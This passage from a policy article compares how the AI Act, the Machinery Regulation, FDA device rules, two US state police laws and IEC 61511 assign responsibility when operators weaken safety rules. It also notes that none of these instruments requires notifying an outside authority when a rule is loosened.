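Staff can also leave a safety system unlocked. In 2017, attackers reprogrammed safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers had a physical key switch that could have prevented this, but staff had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming.

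Some evidence supports giving later changes this much attention. In its report *Out of Control*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 accidents and near misses involving control systems and attributed about a fifth mainly to changes made after the equipment entered service. The incidents are too few to provide a reliable rate, and because they predate IEC 61511, they can't show how well plants follow the standard now.

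### Responsibility without a lock

Only the Machinery Regulation requires a product to refuse dangerous changes by the people who operate it. The other instruments mostly decide who is answerable and what records must exist:

| Instrument | Who is answerable for a weaker safeguard | Who outside might find out | Must the product block the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The hospital, sometimes as the new provider | An authority that requests the logs or receives an incident report | Not explicitly |
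| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer for the design, the owner for a substantial modification | An authority that requests the log | Yes, if an operator's change could create a hazard |
| FDA device rules | The manufacturer, possibly the hospital | FDA or the manufacturer, after an injury | Only if the manufacturer's approved design does so |
| California police law | The police department | A court or defence lawyer who obtains the draft | No |
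| Utah police law | The department and the officer who certifies the report | Anyone who reads the notice, but only that AI was involved | No |
| IEC 61511 | The plant's operator | An inspector who reads the bypass log | No, but access controls and procedures restrict it |

None of these laws or standards requires the deployer to notify an outsider when it loosens a rule, and neither does the US government's new AI contract clause. Requiring a regulator to approve every change would delay necessary corrections. A duty to send the new rule file to an authority would avoid that delay and let the authority compare it with the old one.

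There is too little enforcement so far to show how much these laws deter violations. The AI Act's high-risk duties and the Machinery Regulation haven't started to apply, and no public case is known under either state police law. The Commission's current work under the AI Act concerns the companies that build large models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. IEC 61511 has a longer enforcement record because inspectors can treat it as good practice under existing industrial safety laws. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has accepted the American version on that basis since 2000, and can penalise a plant that ignores it.
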